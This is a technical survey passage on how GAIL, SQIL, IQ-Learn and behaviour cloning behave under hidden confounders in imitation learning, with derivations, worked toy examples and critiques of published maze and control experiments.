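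Recording an extra variable doesn't necessarily help. In an example from Ruan and colleagues, a driver hears a car horn, and a drone records the surrounding traffic but not the horn or the wind. The horn and the wind are each independently 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the traffic variable is 1 when exactly one of them is 1. The driver always acts on the horn, which is correct. In the recordings, the four combinations of traffic and action are equally common and all of them succeed. Inverse reinforcement learning therefore infers a constant reward, under which every policy looks equally good. But every policy based only on the traffic variable earns 0.5, while the driver earns 1, because the traffic variable gives no information about the horn.

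### A single decision gives the same policy as cloning

When there is only one decision, the policy can't affect what it observes. If P(o) is the frequency of observation o, the two occupancy measures are

ρ_E(o, a) = P(o) P(a | o) and ρ_π(o, a) = P(o) π(a | o).

The two distributions are equal only if π(a | o) = P(a | o) for every observation that occurs, and this policy also minimises cloning's log loss. GAIL uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence and cloning uses the KL divergence, but both are zero at the same policy. With unlimited data, a flexible enough policy and no entropy bonus, the two methods learn the same policy.

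At the junction, GAIL's solution is the behaviour cloning policy, which matches the expert's action probabilities given the compass reading. This policy does worse than the expert in both winds, but the discriminator's input doesn't include the wind, so its output stays at 1/2.

GAIL would also push training away from the dependable policy, which ignores the compass and takes the sheltered route two times in three. When the compass points to the exposed route, the expert takes the sheltered one only two times in five. The optimal discriminator therefore gives a probability of D* = (2/3) / (2/3 + 2/5) = 5/8 that a sheltered choice under that compass reading came from the imitator. This lowers the reward for that choice and pushes the policy back towards following the compass.

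An entropy bonus changes the result but does not remove the confounding. As λ grows, the policy moves towards choosing each route half the time, regardless of the compass reading. A robot that did exactly this would succeed 75% of the time in the original wind, but only because the two routes happen to be equally good there. In the stronger wind it would succeed 50% of the time, compared with 51.7% without the bonus.

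When reviewers asked about GAIL in 2020, Zhang and colleagues replied that it does not account for hidden confounders, so it converges to the observed conditional and performs the same as behaviour cloning. They argued this from theory and did not report any runs of GAIL. Their paper is about single decisions, and the derivation above supports their claim in that setting.

They also gave the reviewers two models to show that you can't tell from recordings alone whether imitation will work. In both models, a hidden coin flip determines the expert's action. The reward depends only on the action in the first model, and on whether the action matches the coin in the second. The recordings are identical, but a random imitator does as well as the expert in the first model and half as well in the second.

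### Several decisions can separate the two methods

Any difference in what GAIL and cloning ultimately learn must come from acting over several steps, where the imitator's early actions change what it observes later. Suppose the coin keeps the same value for a whole run of decisions, and the imitator sees its previous action and whether it succeeded. The expert never fails, so cloning learns to repeat an action that has just succeeded but has no data on what to do after a failure.

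GAIL generates that data itself. Half of the imitator's first guesses are wrong, and the discriminator attributes every state that shows a failure to the imitator, whatever the imitator does next. The policy can't avoid the low reward in that state, but switching to the other action makes the following states look like the expert's, so GAIL rewards switching. A fully trained imitator would get at most the first decision of each run wrong. The imitator can recover this way only if the failure is visible and the coin stays the same long enough for it to use what it has learned.

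Tagor and colleagues found similar but inconclusive evidence. They trained GAIL and cloning on all the observed variables in their simulated mazes, including the compass, and tested them after the wind had changed. They also varied how strongly the wind disturbed the compass. In the medium maze, GAIL succeeded in 40.0% of runs at half strength and 38.4% at 85% strength, while cloning fell from 30.6% to zero. At full strength, both scored zero with a limit of 1,000 steps, but with 1,500 steps GAIL succeeded in 26.5% of runs and cloning in 0.5%.

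Tagor and colleagues connect this with earlier theory on how on-policy training can partly recover from a hidden context. But GAIL also practised in the environment, which cloning never does. Its training budget was 500 rounds of 20 runs, which allows up to 10 million steps at the shorter time limit and 15 million at the longer one. We can't tell from this experiment how much each factor contributed. In the large maze at 15% strength, cloning did better than GAIL, succeeding in 18.4% of runs compared with 11.9%.

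Training in the environment doesn't prepare the imitator for a deployment shift either, because the rollouts take place under the training conditions. The compass still predicts the expert's actions there, so the discriminator keeps penalising policies that ignore it.

### Instability and the cost of rollouts

GAIL can also fail for reasons unrelated to hidden variables. The policy and the discriminator train against each other, so each one's objective changes as the other learns. *C-GAIL* (2024) notes that this process is not guaranteed to converge in general, and that existing convergence proofs rely on strong assumptions. It adds a stabilising term, based on control theory, to the training loss. In simulated robot tasks, this made training faster and reduced the swings in the policy's score. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis describe another source of instability. A discriminator that becomes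 overconfident early in training can rate poor behaviour as almost certainly the expert's, and the resulting jump in reward destabilises the policy.

In Ho and Ermon's experiments, the imitator had the same inputs as the expert. On a simulated humanoid with 80 short demonstrations (about 4,000 state-action pairs), GAIL scored 10,201, slightly above the expert's 9,575, while cloning scored 1,397. But GAIL needed 1,500 rounds of practice with 50,000 pairs each, or 75 million pairs in total. Ho and Ermon acknowledge that this is about as much as ordinary reinforcement learning needed to train the experts from the true reward, and they suggest starting from a cloned policy to save time.

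Even without confounding, behaviour cloning outperformed GAIL when demonstrations were scarce on Reacher, a simple task in which an arm moves to a target. With four demonstrations, cloning averaged −11.0, compared with the expert's −4.1. GAIL averaged −67.2, worse than the −43.2 from random actions, though a small entropy bonus raised its average to −32.4.

One way to separate these weaknesses from the effects of confounding is to remove the misleading sensor and see whether the imitator still fails. Tagor and colleagues did this in their mazes by giving GAIL only inputs that a causal diagram marks as safe. GAIL then reached 84.6% of the expert's success rate in the medium maze but only 13.1% in the large one, where cloning with the same inputs reached 71.2%. The GAIL imitator typically navigated the first two-thirds of the large maze well and then got lost. The discriminator can give useful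 feedback on the last third only after the imitator has reached it, and too few practice runs got that far.

The same tests also give a rough measure of the instability. An imitator that doesn't receive the compass is unaffected by the compass disturbance, so its success rate should be similar at every disturbance setting. Without the compass, cloning succeeded between 39.8% and 41.5% of the time across the four settings in the large maze, while GAIL ranged from 7.3% to 25.9%. A gap of several percentage points between two GAIL results in that maze is therefore weak evidence of confounding.

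*Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (2018) reduces the amount of interaction with the environment that GAIL needs by adapting it to off-policy training, which lets the policy learn from rollouts that earlier versions of it produced. It also addresses a bias in GAIL's reward. Since −log D is always positive, each extra step adds to the total reward, so a policy can gain by prolonging a run that the expert would have finished.

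## SQIL under confounding

GAIL must learn a reward and a policy at the same time, and it needs new practice runs in every round. SQIL avoids both by fixing the reward in advance and reusing stored runs. It treats the expert's demonstrations and its own practice runs as equally good evidence of how the environment responds to an action. If a hidden variable influenced the expert's choices, the demonstrations can be misleading evidence of that response, and SQIL carries the error back into its value estimates for earlier steps.

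### Fixed rewards and a soft Q-function

Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2019), in *SQIL*, made a few small changes to soft Q-learning, an existing reinforcement learning algorithm. It keeps transitions, each consisting of a state s, an action a and the next state s′, in a memory called a replay buffer. Training works as follows:

1. Put the expert's transitions in the buffer with a reward of 1 each.
2. Run the current policy and add its transitions with a reward of 0 each.
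3. Draw a batch, half from the expert's transitions and half from the imitator's, and move Q(s, a) closer to a target for each one.
4. Return to step 2.

The target for a transition with reward r is

y = r + γV(s′), with V(s′) = log Σ exp Q(s′, a′), summed over a′.

The policy chooses each action with probability proportional to exp Q(s, a). V is the soft value of a state, which is the expected future reward plus a bonus for keeping later choices random. Because V(s′) is computed from the Q-function, each estimate is trained partly on another estimate, which is called bootstrapping. Many implementations add a temperature T and use exp(Q/T) instead. The lower the temperature, the more often the policy picks the action with the highest Q.

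The imitator learns to return to demonstrated states even though SQIL gives it a reward of 0 for everything it does. In a state the expert never visited, an action that leads back to a demonstrated state has a target of γV(s′), which is high because the expert's transitions from the demonstrated state earn 1. Unlike GAIL in the large maze, SQIL can learn the value of the later parts of a task before the imitator reaches them, because the rewarded transitions are in the buffer from the start.

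### Cloning with information about the dynamics

Reddy and colleagues show that SQIL is close to behaviour cloning with an extra penalty. If the policy comes from a Q-function as above, the cloning loss for one expert step is

−log π(a | s) = V(s) − Q(s, a).

This loss compares actions within a state and ignores where they lead, so Q can take any value in states outside the demonstrations. The penalty addresses this. Any Q-function implies a reward, R = Q(s, a) − γV(s′), and the penalty is λR², which favours Q-functions whose implied rewards are mostly near zero. Completing the square gives the total loss for an expert step:

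V(s) − Q(s, a) + λR² = λ(R − 1/(2λ))² + V(s) − γV(s′) − 1/(4λ).

The squared term is SQIL's training error for a reward of 1/(2λ), which equals 1 when λ is 1/2. The imitator's own steps have no cloning loss, only the penalty, which is SQIL's training error for a reward of 0. If γ = 1, the remaining V terms cancel along each run except for the starting state's value, which SQIL omits.

The penalty contains s′, so it brings in information about the dynamics, meaning how actions change the state. Reddy and colleagues tested how much this matters in Lunar Lander, a simulated landing task, from starting positions absent from the demonstrations. SQIL landed successfully 89% of the time. With γ set to zero, which removes the next state from the target, it managed 41%, and without the imitator's own transitions 12%. Cloning managed 7%. Restoring the starting-state term that SQIL omits lowered success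 to 66%, so the two losses are related but not interchangeable. (All these figures come from each method's best 100 consecutive training episodes.)

Their best-known comparison with GAIL used a car-racing game played from images, with 20 demonstrations. The imitators practised either from the expert's starting position or with the car turned sideways across the track, and these were their average scores:

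| Policy | Same start as the expert | Car turned sideways |
|---|---|---|
| Random | −68 | −21 |
| Behaviour cloning | 698 | −45 |
| GAIL, adapted to Q-learning | −66 | −97 |
| SQIL | 704 | 375 |
| Expert | 704 | 480 |

SQIL learned to turn back onto the road, while the cloned policy tended to drive straight into the grass. This result mattered in 2019 because it showed that a policy trained by imitation could recover from unfamiliar states without a learned reward. It is weaker evidence that fixed rewards beat a working discriminator, because GAIL did no better than random driving even from the expert's starting position. In Lunar Lander, GAIL reached 98% with its original reward, which happened to favour ending an episode quickly. None of these experiments tested hidden confounders.

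### One decision at the junction

SQIL gives every expert step a reward of 1, however the run turned out, which encourages the agent to return to whatever the expert did. The underlying model also assigns higher values to more frequent choices. At the junction, the two routes were equally good, but the expert took the sheltered route twice as often as the exposed one because of the way it was facing. At T = 1, the model would therefore assign the sheltered route a value ln 2, or about 0.69, higher than that of the exposed one.

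Tagor and colleagues suspect that SQIL depends more than behaviour cloning on having a good expert, but their evidence is thin. In a maze where the expert succeeded only 7% of the time, SQIL and behaviour cloning both scored 8% when given safe inputs.

With a single decision there is no next state, so the target is just the reward. For a given observation, Q settles at the average reward of each action in the mixed batches, which is the share of those transitions that came from the expert:

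q(a) = p(a) / (p(a) + π(a)).

Here p is the observed conditional and π is the imitator's policy. This expression equals 1 − D*, where D* is the output of GAIL's ideal discriminator. *LS-IQ* (Al-Hafez, Tateo and colleagues, 2023) derives a reward of the same form, up to shift and scale, from a related objective. SQIL therefore uses averaging to obtain the quantity that GAIL trains a classifier to estimate and, like GAIL, can't take the wind into account.

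The policy has to satisfy π(a) ∝ exp(q(a)/T), where q itself depends on π. When the compass points to the sheltered route, p is 6/7 for that route and 1/7 for the other. The SQIL figures below are calculated for this text and are not experimental results. They assume unlimited data and a buffer whose practice half comes from the final policy.

| Policy | Follows compass to sheltered route | Follows compass to exposed route | Success, original wind | Success, stronger wind |
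|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloned probabilities | 0.86 | 0.60 | 0.721 | 0.517 |
| SQIL, T = 0.1 | 0.78 | 0.57 | 0.728 | 0.516 |
| SQIL, T = 1 | 0.58 | 0.52 | 0.743 | 0.505 |

SQIL follows the compass less often than the clone, but only because it acts more randomly. This randomness, like GAIL's entropy bonus, helps slightly in the original wind and hurts slightly in the stronger one.

At T = 1, SQIL can't represent the expert's six-to-one preference. Both values of q lie between 0 and 1, so the policy can favour one action by a factor of at most e, or about 2.7. As T approaches zero, the solution approaches the observed conditional. Tagor and colleagues kept the temperature between 0.001 and 0.1 in their experiments. At those temperatures, SQIL would follow the compass 78% to 86% of the time in this example. Longer tasks allow larger differences in Q because rewards add up over many steps. The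 T = 1 row therefore probably overstates how random SQIL would be in a maze.

Reddy and colleagues left open whether SQIL matches the expert's occupancy measure given unlimited demonstrations. The junction shows that, at a positive temperature, SQIL doesn't match it in general. Where SQIL comes close to matching it, it reproduces the confounded policy.

Furuyama, Kuyoshi and Yamane (2024) criticise the fixed rewards for a different reason in *Extrinsicaly Rewarded Soft Q Imitation Learning with Discriminator*. As the imitator improves, SQIL keeps giving a reward of 0 to behaviour that looks just like the expert's, which adds noise to training. Their version trains a discriminator to estimate the probability that a transition came from the expert. Every transition receives half that probability as its reward, and expert transitions receive an extra 1/2. With four demonstrations in HalfCheetah,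 a simulated running task, this raised the average score from 144 to 1,608.

This change wouldn't help with the compass, though. An ideal discriminator outputs q(a), so the average reward for an action is q(a)/2 from the discriminator plus q(a)/2 from the expert's bonus, which again adds up to q(a). The change can reduce noise, but it doesn't alter the solution to the one-step problem.

### Adding a next step to the hidden coin

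In tasks with several steps, SQIL also requires that a recorded state and action give the same distribution over next states whoever chose the action. In symbols, P(s′ | s, a) in the expert's recordings must equal P(s′ | s, do(a)). For rewards, *Transportable Offline Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* (2026) makes the same distinction between observing an action and setting it.

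The hidden coin, which only the expert sees, shows what happens when this fails. Suppose the action that matches the coin leads to a good state and the other action leads to a bad one. Whichever action we look at, these are the chances of reaching the good state:

| Source of the transitions | Chance of reaching the good state |
|---|---|
| Expert | 1 |
| Random imitator | 1/2 |
| Evenly mixed buffer | 3/4 |

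The correct estimate for an imitator that can't see the coin is 1/2, but SQIL's estimate would stay at 3/4 even after a million more practice runs, because SQIL always draws half of each batch from the demonstrations. In ordinary reinforcement learning, by contrast, an agent with enough experience of its own eventually learns the true effects of its actions, as Gasse, Grasset and colleagues (2021) point out in *Causal Reinforcement Learning using Observational and Interventional Data*. Bareinboim and colleagues note that existing methods for moving from recorded data to live practice generally assume there are no unobserved confounders.

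The effect on the Q-function is easy to calculate if γ = 1 and each run ends with one more step that offers no choice. The good state appears in every expert run and half of the imitator's, so its average reward is 1/(1 + 1/2) = 2/3. The bad state appears only in the imitator's runs, so its average reward is 0. The first action has an average reward of 1/2. SQIL therefore values the first action at 1/2 + 3/4 × 2/3 = 1, whereas using the imitator's actual chance of reaching the good state gives 1/2 + 1/2 × 2/3 = 5/6.

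In this example the error does not affect the choice, because SQIL overvalues both actions equally. But the errors can also differ between actions. Gasse and colleagues describe a door with two buttons and a light that is red 60% of the time. Button A opens the door when the light is red, and button B opens it when the light is green. A colour-blind person should press A, which works 60% of the time. Suppose the recordings come from someone who can see the colour and presses A 90% of the time when the light is red and 40% of the time when it is green. In these recordings, A opens the door 77% of the times it is pressed and B 80%, so they favour B, the wrong button for a colour-blind person.

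Mixing in an equal number of random presses changes the figures to 70% for A and 55% for B. Both are still too high, but A is ahead again. SQIL's own practice can therefore restore the right order sometimes, but not always. In a variant of the coin example, a risky action reaches the good state only on heads, and a safe one reaches it 60% of the time whatever the coin shows. The expert takes the risky action on heads and the safe one on tails. In the evenly mixed buffer, the risky action reaches the good state 75% of the time and the safe action 60%, although the risky action's true rate is only 50%. The expert and a random imitator both take each action half the time, so the immediate rewards are equal and can't correct the ranking. SQIL would start to favour the worse action, but that action's average reward would fall as SQIL took it more often, which would limit the drift.

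Gasse and colleagues compared simply pooling recorded and practice data with modelling the two sources separately, using the door problem and a longer puzzle. Modelling them separately produced an accurate model from fewer practice runs. The problems were small and the experiments didn't test SQIL, but the pooling error is the same in SQIL.

### How bootstrapping spreads the error

Zhu, Yu and Zhang (2022), in *Causal Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Observational Data*, analyse the same fault in reinforcement learning from recordings alone. If a hidden variable affects both the action and the next state, the training loss averages over the recorded dynamics, so the resulting value function is wrong for the agent that will use it, even though it is right for the recordings. Their argument covers soft actor-critic, which Tagor and colleagues used to build SQIL for continuous actions. In SQIL,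 half of each batch comes from the agent's own practice, which reduces the error but does not remove it.

Bootstrapping then carries the error to earlier, unconfounded steps. If SQIL overvalues the state before the coin toss by 1/6, the target for an action leading to that state is too high by γ/6, and the target one step earlier is too high by γ²/6. At γ = 0.99, the value used in the maze experiments, 37% of the error remains 100 steps back. If every transition is confounded and adds an error of b in the same direction, the total can approach b/(1 − γ), or 100b.

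Cloning has no value estimates, so it can't spread errors this way. GAIL counts future rewards, but over the imitator's own runs, where the imitator's actions really did lead to the next states. A confounded discriminator can still give GAIL the wrong rewards. SQIL can also have wrong rewards, and it can misestimate where its actions lead.

The maze experiments fit this account. When SQIL's inputs included the compass, it succeeded in 80.2% of runs in the medium maze with the disturbance at 15% strength, but in none at 50%, where cloning and GAIL still succeeded in some runs. Without the compass, SQIL stayed between 82.6% and 90.7% at every strength, so general instability doesn't explain the drop to zero. Tagor and colleagues attribute it to bootstrapping, which amplifies the false association between the compass and the expert's actions. This explanation is reasonable, but they didn't test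 it separately, for example by lowering γ to see whether SQIL then failed more gradually.

Reusing old data doesn't fully explain the collapse either. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2022) prove in *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts* that on-policy imitators can recover from early mistakes about a hidden context in cases where off-policy ones may not. But their main example of an off-policy method is behaviour cloning, which doesn't act in the environment during training. SQIL does, so when the coin keeps its value for a whole run, SQIL can learn, like GAIL, to switch actions after a visible failure. The data on what follows a failure all come from the imitator and are unconfounded. Both actions earn 0 there, but switching leads to a state the expert also visited, so SQIL gives switching the higher value.

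## IQ-Learn under confounding

IQ-Learn infers a reward from the demonstrations, rather than fixing one in advance as SQIL does, and it does not use GAIL's discriminator. It is a form of inverse reinforcement learning, which Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis describe as learning "why" the expert acts and not only "how". If the expert acted partly on a variable missing from the data, IQ-Learn can explain the expert's choices only through the recorded variables, and the reward it infers can rank the actions in the wrong order.

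### From a game over rewards to a single function

Garg, Chakraborty and colleagues (2021), in *IQ-Learn*, started from maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, a game between a reward function r and a policy π:

max over r, min over π:  E_E[r(s, a)] − E_π[r(s, a)] − H(π) − ψ(r).

E_E and E_π are discounted totals over a run, averaged over the expert's runs and the imitator's. The reward side of the game looks for a function under which the expert outscores the imitator, and the policy side tries to close the gap while staying as random as possible. The regulariser ψ is a penalty that stops the reward from growing without limit. GAIL plays a game of this form by training two networks against each other. Garg and colleagues reduced it to a search for one function:

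1. **Replace the reward with a soft Q-function.** For a fixed policy, Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γE[V(s′)], where V(s) is the average of Q(s, a) − log π(a | s) over the policy's actions. (Some later work, such as *RIZE* (2025), multiplies the logarithm by an adjustable weight.) Rearranging gives r(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γE[V(s′)]. Each reward function corresponds to exactly one Q-function, so a search over Q-functions loses nothing.
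2. **Solve for the policy.** For a given Q, the best policy chooses each action with probability proportional to exp Q(s, a), as in SQIL. V(s) is then log Σ exp Q(s, a).
3. **Simplify the imitator's part.** Substituting the new expression for r into E_π[r] + H(π) gives a sum in which each state's value appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. Only the value of the starting state, E[V(s₀)], survives.
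4. **Choose the regulariser.** The usual choice is ψ(r) = λE_E[r²], which penalises large rewards on the expert's data.

The result is a single objective:

max over Q:  E_E[R − λR²] − E[V(s₀)], with R = Q(s, a) − γE[V(s′)].

Garg and colleagues proved that the solution is unique and matches that of the original game. To see what it does, hold the policy fixed. The best reward is then

r(s, a) = (1 − ρ_π(s, a)/ρ_E(s, a)) / 2λ,

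which is positive for pairs that the imitator visits too rarely and negative for pairs it visits too often. Putting this back into the game leaves

(1/4λ) Σ (ρ_π − ρ_E)² / ρ_E − H(π).

The sum is the chi-squared divergence between the two occupancy measures. IQ-Learn therefore has much the same goal as GAIL but uses a different divergence. Like GAIL, it cannot detect differences in the unobserved variables, because the occupancy measures cover only the recorded ones.

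### Offline and online training

In practice, estimating V(s₀) from starting states alone led to overfitting. Garg and colleagues used a substitute that works for any run:

Σ γᵗ [V(sₜ) − γV(sₜ₊₁)] = V(s₀).

All the other terms cancel, so the estimate can use transitions from anywhere in a run. Offline IQ-Learn takes them from the demonstrations and never acts in the environment. Online IQ-Learn takes half from the demonstrations and half from the imitator's own runs.

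For one expert step, the offline loss is

V(s) − Q(s, a) + λR².

This is the penalised cloning loss from which Reddy and colleagues derived SQIL, applied to expert steps only.

In a three-state task lasting 100 steps, the single demonstration never visited one of the states, but the imitator landed there half the time. Behaviour cloning had no data for that state and averaged a reward of 54. By practising in the task, SQIL and online IQ-Learn both learned which action led back to the demonstrated state, and both scored 100. This worked because an action in this task has the same effect whoever chooses it, which may not be true when there is a hidden confounder.

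### What IQ-Learn assumes about the expert

The rule that action probabilities are proportional to exp Q also models the demonstrator as an expert who nearly maximises a reward, with some randomness, and who makes a mistake less often the more reward it loses. The reward must be a function of the recorded states and actions, so any other influence on the expert's choices, including a weak expert's bad habits, appears in the model as a preference or as randomness.

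With a single decision there is no next state, so R is just Q. Without the regulariser, the objective becomes

E_E[Q(o, a) − V(o)] = E_E[log π(a | o)].

This is the log-likelihood of the expert's actions, which behaviour cloning maximises. At the junction, IQ-Learn would therefore learn the same probabilities as the clone and have the same success rates.

Unlike cloning, it also returns a reward. The expert takes the sheltered route six times as often as the exposed one when the compass points to it, so the recovered reward for that route is higher by ln 6, or 1.79. When the compass points to the exposed route, the ratio is three to two in the other direction, a difference of ln 1.5, or 0.41. The table compares these rewards with how often each route would really succeed in the original wind, if the robot were sent down it after a given compass reading:

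| Compass points to | Route with the higher recovered reward | Success, exposed route | Success, sheltered route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sheltered | Sheltered, by 1.79 | 0.857 | 0.750 |
| Exposed | Exposed, by 0.41 | 0.600 | 0.750 |

The recovered reward favours the worse route in both cases. When the compass needle points to the sheltered route, the air is calm six times in seven, so the exposed route is the better choice. IQ-Learn's data doesn't include which way the expert was facing, so the reward it recovers favours whichever route the needle points to.

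The match with cloning isn't limited to single decisions. If the demonstrations supply the starting-state term, the objective without its regulariser is

E_E[Q(s, a) − γV(s′)] − E_E[V(s) − γV(s′)] = E_E[log π(a | s)].

The next-state values cancel, whether or not a hidden variable influenced them. But the likelihood alone doesn't determine Q. As in the derivation of SQIL, this also requires the penalty on implied rewards, which depends on the dynamics and any confounding of them.

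### One state and action, two rewards

Garg and colleagues recover the reward for a transition as

r(s, a, s′) = Q(s, a) − γV(s′),

and average over next states to get r(s, a). The average is well defined if an action leads to the same distribution of next states for everyone. With a hidden confounder, it depends on whose transitions go into it.

The risky and safe actions from the SQIL discussion illustrate this. The expert sees the hidden coin, so it takes the risky action only on heads, when that action works, and the safe one otherwise. It reaches the good state in 80% of runs, compared with 55% for an imitator that picks at random. When training includes practice data, the good state therefore gets a higher value than the bad one. We write Δ for this difference and assume that the two actions have equal Q because the expert takes them equally often.

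| Source of the transitions | Risky action reaches good state | Safe action reaches good state | Recovered reward, safe minus risky |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 100% | 60% | +0.4γΔ |
| Random imitator | 50% | 60% | −0.1γΔ |

The risky action never fails in the expert's data, yet the expert picks the safe action half the time. Under IQ-Learn's model, the expert must therefore be getting an extra reward for the safe action, and the fitted value is 0.4γΔ. The effect of the hidden coin appears as a preference for safety. With the same Q-function, the imitator's data give a small preference for the risky action.

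This matters most to anyone who wants to use the reward itself, for example to train a new policy. Suppose the reward recovered from the expert's transitions were used to train an agent that couldn't see the coin. The safe action would keep its original Q, since its outcomes are the same for the agent as for the expert. The risky action's Q would fall by 0.5γΔ, because the action would now fail half the time. The agent would choose the safe action, which is correct in this example. But it would also choose the safe action if that action reached the good state only 10% of the time, because the recovered reward would compensate for every failure seen in the demonstrations.

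Garg and colleagues acknowledge that the rewards IQ-Learn recovers depend on the environment's dynamics and don't transfer easily. On Hopper, these rewards had a correlation of 0.99 with the true ones, compared with 0.90 for GAIL and 0.72 for SQIL. On Pong, IQ-Learn's correlation was only 0.67. These benchmarks had no hidden confounder built in, so the correlations are not evidence that a recovered reward can be trusted when there is one.

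Offline training uses only the expert demonstrations, so it avoids the contradiction between them and the learner's own rollouts. But the Q-function it learns would be correct only if the risky action always worked. Online training has to fit both sources with one Q-value per action, which leads to the same mixed-buffer error as in SQIL.

### The formal relation to SQIL

Garg and colleagues object to SQIL's fixed rewards. The same state-action pair gets a reward of 1 or 0 depending on whether it was sampled from the expert's data or the imitator's. They argue that this makes the solution depend on the sampling and can destabilise training near the end. IQ-Learn's reward depends instead on how often the expert and the imitator visit the pair.

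The contrast is weaker in practice. For continuous control, Garg and colleagues also penalised large rewards on the imitator's data, because this made training more stable. Al-Hafez and colleagues worked out what the change does. Write r for the implied reward and suppose the penalty has weight c, split evenly between the two sources. For a fixed policy, the critic (the network that estimates Q) then minimises

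−E_E[r] + E_π[r] + (c/2)(E_E[r²] + E_π[r²]).

Completing the squares turns this, up to a constant, into

(c/2)(E_E[(r − 1/c)²] + E_π[(r + 1/c)²]).

Since r is Q(s, a) minus the discounted next-state value, these are the errors of a Q-function trained with a fixed reward of 1/c for the expert and −1/c for the imitator. With c = 2, the rewards are 1/2 and −1/2, which are SQIL's rewards of 1 and 0 with 1/2 subtracted from each. If all runs have the same length, subtracting the same amount from every reward doesn't change which policy is best.

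The divergence changes too. The original regulariser compares the imitator with the expert directly, and the best reward can fall without limit where the expert almost never goes. The shared penalty compares the expert with an even mixture of expert and imitator, and the best reward becomes

r(s, a) = (1/c)(ρ_E − ρ_π)/(ρ_E + ρ_π),

which always lies between −1/c and 1/c. Al-Hafez and colleagues credit this bound for the more stable training. They also point out a cost that earlier work had missed: the penalty now depends on the policy, so choosing actions in proportion to exp Q no longer solves the original game exactly.

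For a single decision, the practical version of IQ-Learn at temperature T has the same solution as SQIL at temperature cT/2. With c = 1 and T = 0.1, IQ-Learn would follow the compass 82% of the time when it points to the sheltered route and 58% of the time when it points to the exposed one. Its success rate would be 72.5% in the original wind and about 52% in the stronger one, nearly the same as cloning. These figures come from solving the equations, not from an experiment.

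A learned reward does no better than a fixed one on a confounded pair. Take the hidden coin again, where the expert's first action always leads to the good state and the imitator's does so half the time, followed by a last step without a choice. Set c and γ to 1, so that the fixed rewards are 1 and −1, and hold the next state's value constant during each update, as is common in practice. The good state ends up with a value of 1/3, the bad state with −1, and both first actions with a Q of 0. The recovered reward for the first action is then

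- 0 − 1/3 = −1/3 on the expert's transitions, and
- 0 − (1/3 − 1)/2 = +1/3, on average, on the imitator's.

The training targets were 1 and −1, but the recovered rewards came out in the opposite order. SQIL's Q-function contains the same compromise, but people don't normally recover a reward from it, so the error is less noticeable.

The two methods behave differently when runs can end early. IQ-Learn assigns a value of zero to everything after a run ends. If each of the imitator's own steps earns −1/c, it can avoid further negative reward by ending the run. Al-Hafez and colleagues demonstrated the problem on a task where a point had to reach a goal without touching a surrounding zone that ended the run. IQ-Learn did not reach the goal consistently until they corrected the value of finished runs. The task involved no hidden variable, so an IQ-Learn imitator that ends runs early isn't necessarily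 confounded.

### Which loss Tagor and colleagues used

The confounded-maze experiments call for extra care, because Tagor and colleagues give two different critic losses for IQ-Learn. The one in their main text adds two terms:

- On expert transitions, the squared implied reward, (Q(s, a) − γV(s′))².
- On practice transitions, the squared gap between log π(a | s) and Q(s, a) − V(s).

Neither term favours the expert's actions. When there is only one decision, a Q-function that is zero everywhere minimises the expert term, whatever the expert did.

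Their pseudocode has a chi-squared loss instead:

−E_E[r] + ½E_all[r²].

Here the averages are over a training batch, half from the expert and half from practice, and E_all covers both halves. The training details in their appendix match this version, with a chi-squared loss over the combined data and, for the ant mazes, next-state values averaged over 16 sampled actions, as in the pseudocode.

But the pseudocode also leaves out the V(s₀) term from Garg and colleagues' objective, or any substitute for it. Completing the squares again gives

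¼E_E[(r − 2)²] + ¼E_π[r²] − 1.

This is SQIL's loss with a reward of 2 for the expert instead of 1. The training updates also have the same form, because the next-state values come from a slowly updated copy of the network, as in Tagor and colleagues' SQIL. Doubling the reward affects the policy in the same way as halving the temperature. Their code tunes the temperature automatically, which would cancel most of the difference unless the temperature reached one of its limits.

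If the experiments followed the pseudocode, their versions of SQIL and IQ-Learn were nearly the same method. That would explain why IQ-Learn, when the compass was among its inputs, closely matched SQIL's results in the medium maze, including the drop to zero at 50% disturbance. IQ-Learn's drop would then add little independent evidence about how confounding affects methods that infer a reward, and a difference between the two methods' scores may be due more to sampling and tuning than to whether the reward was learned or fixed.

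## Inferring a hidden context from history

When a hidden variable stays the same for a whole run, its effects build up in what the imitator observes, and an imitator with memory may be able to infer it. Swamy and colleagues call such a variable a context if only the expert can see it. In *Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, Vuorio, Brehmer and colleagues (2022) give the example of a driver who knows the weather forecast and slows down when the roads are icy. An imitator without the forecast could still detect ice from how the car handles.

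Memory also creates a new way to fail, called latching. In the demonstrations, a fast car meant that the driver knew the road was clear. If the imitator happens to set off fast, its own speed looks like the same evidence, so it keeps going fast. Swamy describes driving policies that begin to turn and keep turning, so the car goes round in circles. Reports of latching in steering, braking and acceleration go back to 2006.

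Engineers often create hidden contexts on purpose. They train an expert that sees the full state in simulation, then train a robot to imitate it from camera images. *Plan-Conditioned Imitation for Robust Object Retrieval under Self-Occlusion in Dense Clutter* (2026) notes that situations can then look identical to the robot but require different actions.

### The five-armed bandit

Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, studied the problem in a bandit, a task in which each step consists of pulling one of several levers, or arms. One of five arms is correct, each with equal probability, and it stays correct for the whole run. The expert knows which one it is. Swamy and colleagues describe the task with two error rates:

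- The expert pulls the correct arm with probability 1 − ε_exp, and each of the other four with probability ε_exp/4.
- A pull gives positive feedback if the arm is correct and negative feedback if it isn't, except that the feedback flips with probability ε_obs.

Pulling the correct arm earns a reward of 1. The imitator sees the pulls and the feedback, but not the rewards or the correct arm. A wrong pull has no lasting consequences, so the imitator can experiment.

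Let h be a history of pulls aᵢ and feedback oᵢ, and let c be the correct arm. If the expert produced the history, Bayes' rule gives

p_clone(c | h) ∝ p(c) Πᵢ π_E(aᵢ | c) P(oᵢ | c, aᵢ).

The factor π_E belongs there because the expert chose each pull knowing c. If the imitator produced the history, the probability of each pull depended only on the earlier history. That probability is the same for every c, so it cancels:

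p_do(c | h) ∝ p(c) Πᵢ P(oᵢ | c, aᵢ).

This second formula treats the past pulls as interventions, in the sense of do(a). Either belief gives a policy:

π(a | h) = Σ p(c | h) π_E(a | c), summed over c.

In other words, the imitator draws an arm from its belief and acts as the expert would if that arm were correct.

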